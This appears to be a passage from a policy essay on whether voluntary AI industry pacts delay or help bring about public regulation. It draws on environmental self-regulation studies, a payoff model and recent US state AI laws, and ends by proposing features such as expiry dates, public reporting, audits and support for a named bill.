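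Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the model on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their releases as the threat increased. King and Lenox found no sign that joining Responsible Care made companies reduce pollution faster. The studies used different methods, but together they suggest that the threat of regulation reduced pollution more than membership of a voluntary programme did.

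Experiments show that this kind of forestalling can work on real people. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The wide membership that makes a pacing pact more effective may therefore also do the most to weaken demand for a law.

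Replacing a law with self-regulation is not always a loss. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation can lower the costs of reaching an arrangement, though its benefits may be smaller than those of public regulation and depend on companies doing what they claim. For frontier AI, a false promise could also delay a campaign for stronger limits until it is too late, because a dangerous model might appear before anyone discovers that companies were restraining themselves less than they had promised.

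### How voluntary practice leads to a law

Private action can also make a law easier to pass. Suppose companies still provide 7, but their experience and support reduce the cost of the campaign from 4 to 1. The law would add 3, which is now more than the campaign costs, so the public campaigns, gets the law and ends up with a net 9. The companies do as much voluntarily as before, but now they help bring about a law instead of preventing one.

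Companies can make legislation easier by adopting safeguards first. Legislators can then copy rules that companies have tried, so they have less to invent and fewer mistakes to fear. The Regulatory Review points out that when some companies already follow a standard, this should dispel most doubts about whether others can afford it. A company that already spends, say, $50 million a year on a safeguard also has a commercial reason to support a law requiring it, because the law would remove the advantage of competitors that skip it.

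The last reason is useful, but a company that lobbies for its own practices may be asking for the version of the rule that suits it best. Legislators can use the company's experience without copying its definitions, and should ask smaller competitors and independent experts whether another method would give the same protection.

When companies announce a change in practice, public support for making that practice compulsory can also increase. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found this effect in two experiments on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, though it depended on people's politics. The result is consistent with the finding that modest programmes can reduce demand for stricter laws, because a person may support writing a company's existing practice into law and still see less need to go beyond it. Voluntary promises by AI firms could similarly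 help to pass a disclosure law while making it harder to pass a limit on the pace of development.

### Which cases fit

The smog agreement is the best example of forestalling regulation, since a car company wrote in one of its documents that announcing a device early might slow regulators. The White House accord may have a similar effect, but it is too recent to tell.

The company safety frameworks better fit the mechanism in which private commitments lead to public regulation, since California, New York, Illinois and the EU all built on them. The California emissions agreement fits it too, because federal regulators treated the companies' commitments to California as evidence that cleaner cars were feasible when they tightened national emissions standards in 2021. Membership in the brokers' association also became compulsory, but that took 44 years.

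The same voluntary arrangement can both help and delay public regulation. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators disclosure rules to adopt, but the laws that followed let each company choose its own limits. The frameworks may have made disclosure easy to enact while postponing harder rules. But stricter rules might have failed anyway, and without the frameworks there might have been no laws at all.

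### Telling cause from coincidence

Researchers cannot tell from the order of events whether a private promise sped up or delayed a later law, because a growing threat of regulation may cause both the promise and the law. If companies make promises when they expect legislators to act, promises will tend to come before laws even if each promise delays the law that follows it. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the promise.

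Comparing provisions within the laws is one way to test whether private practice helps legislation. If it does, legislators should more often enact safeguards that companies already use. The state laws fit this prediction, since they kept safety frameworks and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. But this pattern could also arise because companies accept cheap rules and fight expensive ones. A better test is whether legislators enacted costly practices that some companies had already adopted.

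New York dropped the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic promised a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, and in July Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement. This sequence is consistent with private practice making such a requirement easier to enact. But Illinois had different legislators, and by then both Anthropic and OpenAI supported its bill, so comparing the two states cannot show that private practice made the difference.

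Researchers would get better evidence by comparing a larger set of similar states in which legislators learned about a company's practice at different times. They could also repeat the environmental experiments with AI, telling only some legislators and voters about a proposed pact, then asking all of them about the same bill. Companies' internal records would help to establish their intentions, as they did in the smog case, but the results may differ from what a company intended. A company that hopes to prevent a law may accidentally give legislators the rules they need.

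### Making a pact a step toward law

Judging by the model, five features would make a private pact more likely to lead to a law: an expiry date, public reporting, outside audit, open membership and support for a named bill. The recent arrangements have some of them.

| Feature | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris call, 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
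| Expiry date | No date, but meant to last until regulation covers the same issues | None | None announced | None reported |
| Public reporting | Models' abilities and limits | Not required | Non-sensitive test results | Not settled |
| Outside audit of compliance | None | Yes | None, but easier testing by outside experts | Planned, with certified auditors |
| Open membership | Nine companies joined later | Six companies signed | Companies, states and non-profits signed | Not settled |
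| Named bill | None | None | None | None reported |

Without an expiry date, a temporary measure can become permanent because nobody gets round to replacing it. An expiry date also forces the companies to defend the pact again, when the public can compare its results with the original promise. But a fixed date weakens enforcement. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each company holds back because a breach would bring retaliation later. No retaliation can follow the last round, so both companies race in it. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

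A renewable term reduces this problem. An outside body could decide at the end of each period whether the pact should continue, so no company would know which round is the last. If a company has a discount factor of 0.75 and expects an 80 per cent chance of renewal, its effective factor is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is still above the 0.5 needed to sustain the pact. The pact should also end when a law covers the same conduct. As that date approaches, deposits or legal penalties would have to replace the threat of retaliation.

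Public reports let people see whether they are getting 7 or 3. They should use a common format that outsiders help to choose, so that a company cannot publish only the tests it passes. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that a developer could start alone by publishing a map of how it governs its systems and a register of its decisions. These records disclose little about what its models can do, which limits what competitors learn and probably limits the antitrust risk.

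An audit checks whether the reports are true. If it lowers the public's payoff by 0.5 but reveals that the promised 7 is really 3 while there is still time to campaign for the law, the public can end up with 10 − 4 − 0.5 = 5.5 instead of 3. The audit is much less useful if only the company's board sees it, as under the White House accord, because the public would not know that it needed to campaign.

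Open membership means that any developer can join on published terms and meet the standard without buying anything from a member. This makes a pact harder to use against newcomers and gives legislators evidence from more than the largest companies. It also increases coverage, which may make the pact better at forestalling public regulation, based on evidence from Malhotra and colleagues. A pact that includes the whole industry therefore has the greatest need for an expiry date.

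Governments can encourage companies to join private schemes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies authorised and overseen by government certify developers that opt in. In return, the developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. This arrangement would attract members and give a public agency a role from the start, but the protection would also remove one of the developers' reasons to prevent misuse. A shorter or partial protection would reduce the harm to the public if the certifier proved too lenient.

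None of the four arrangements includes support for a named bill, the feature that most directly lowers the cost of a campaign. Members of a pact could publish the bill they want, including the limits on themselves, and promise not to fund opposition to it. Anthropic and OpenAI separately supported the Illinois bill, which shows that leading developers can agree on a specific text, but that bill did not limit the pace of development. Members of a pacing pact would need to support one that did. Otherwise, the law that replaced the pact could leave out the restraint they said was most urgent.
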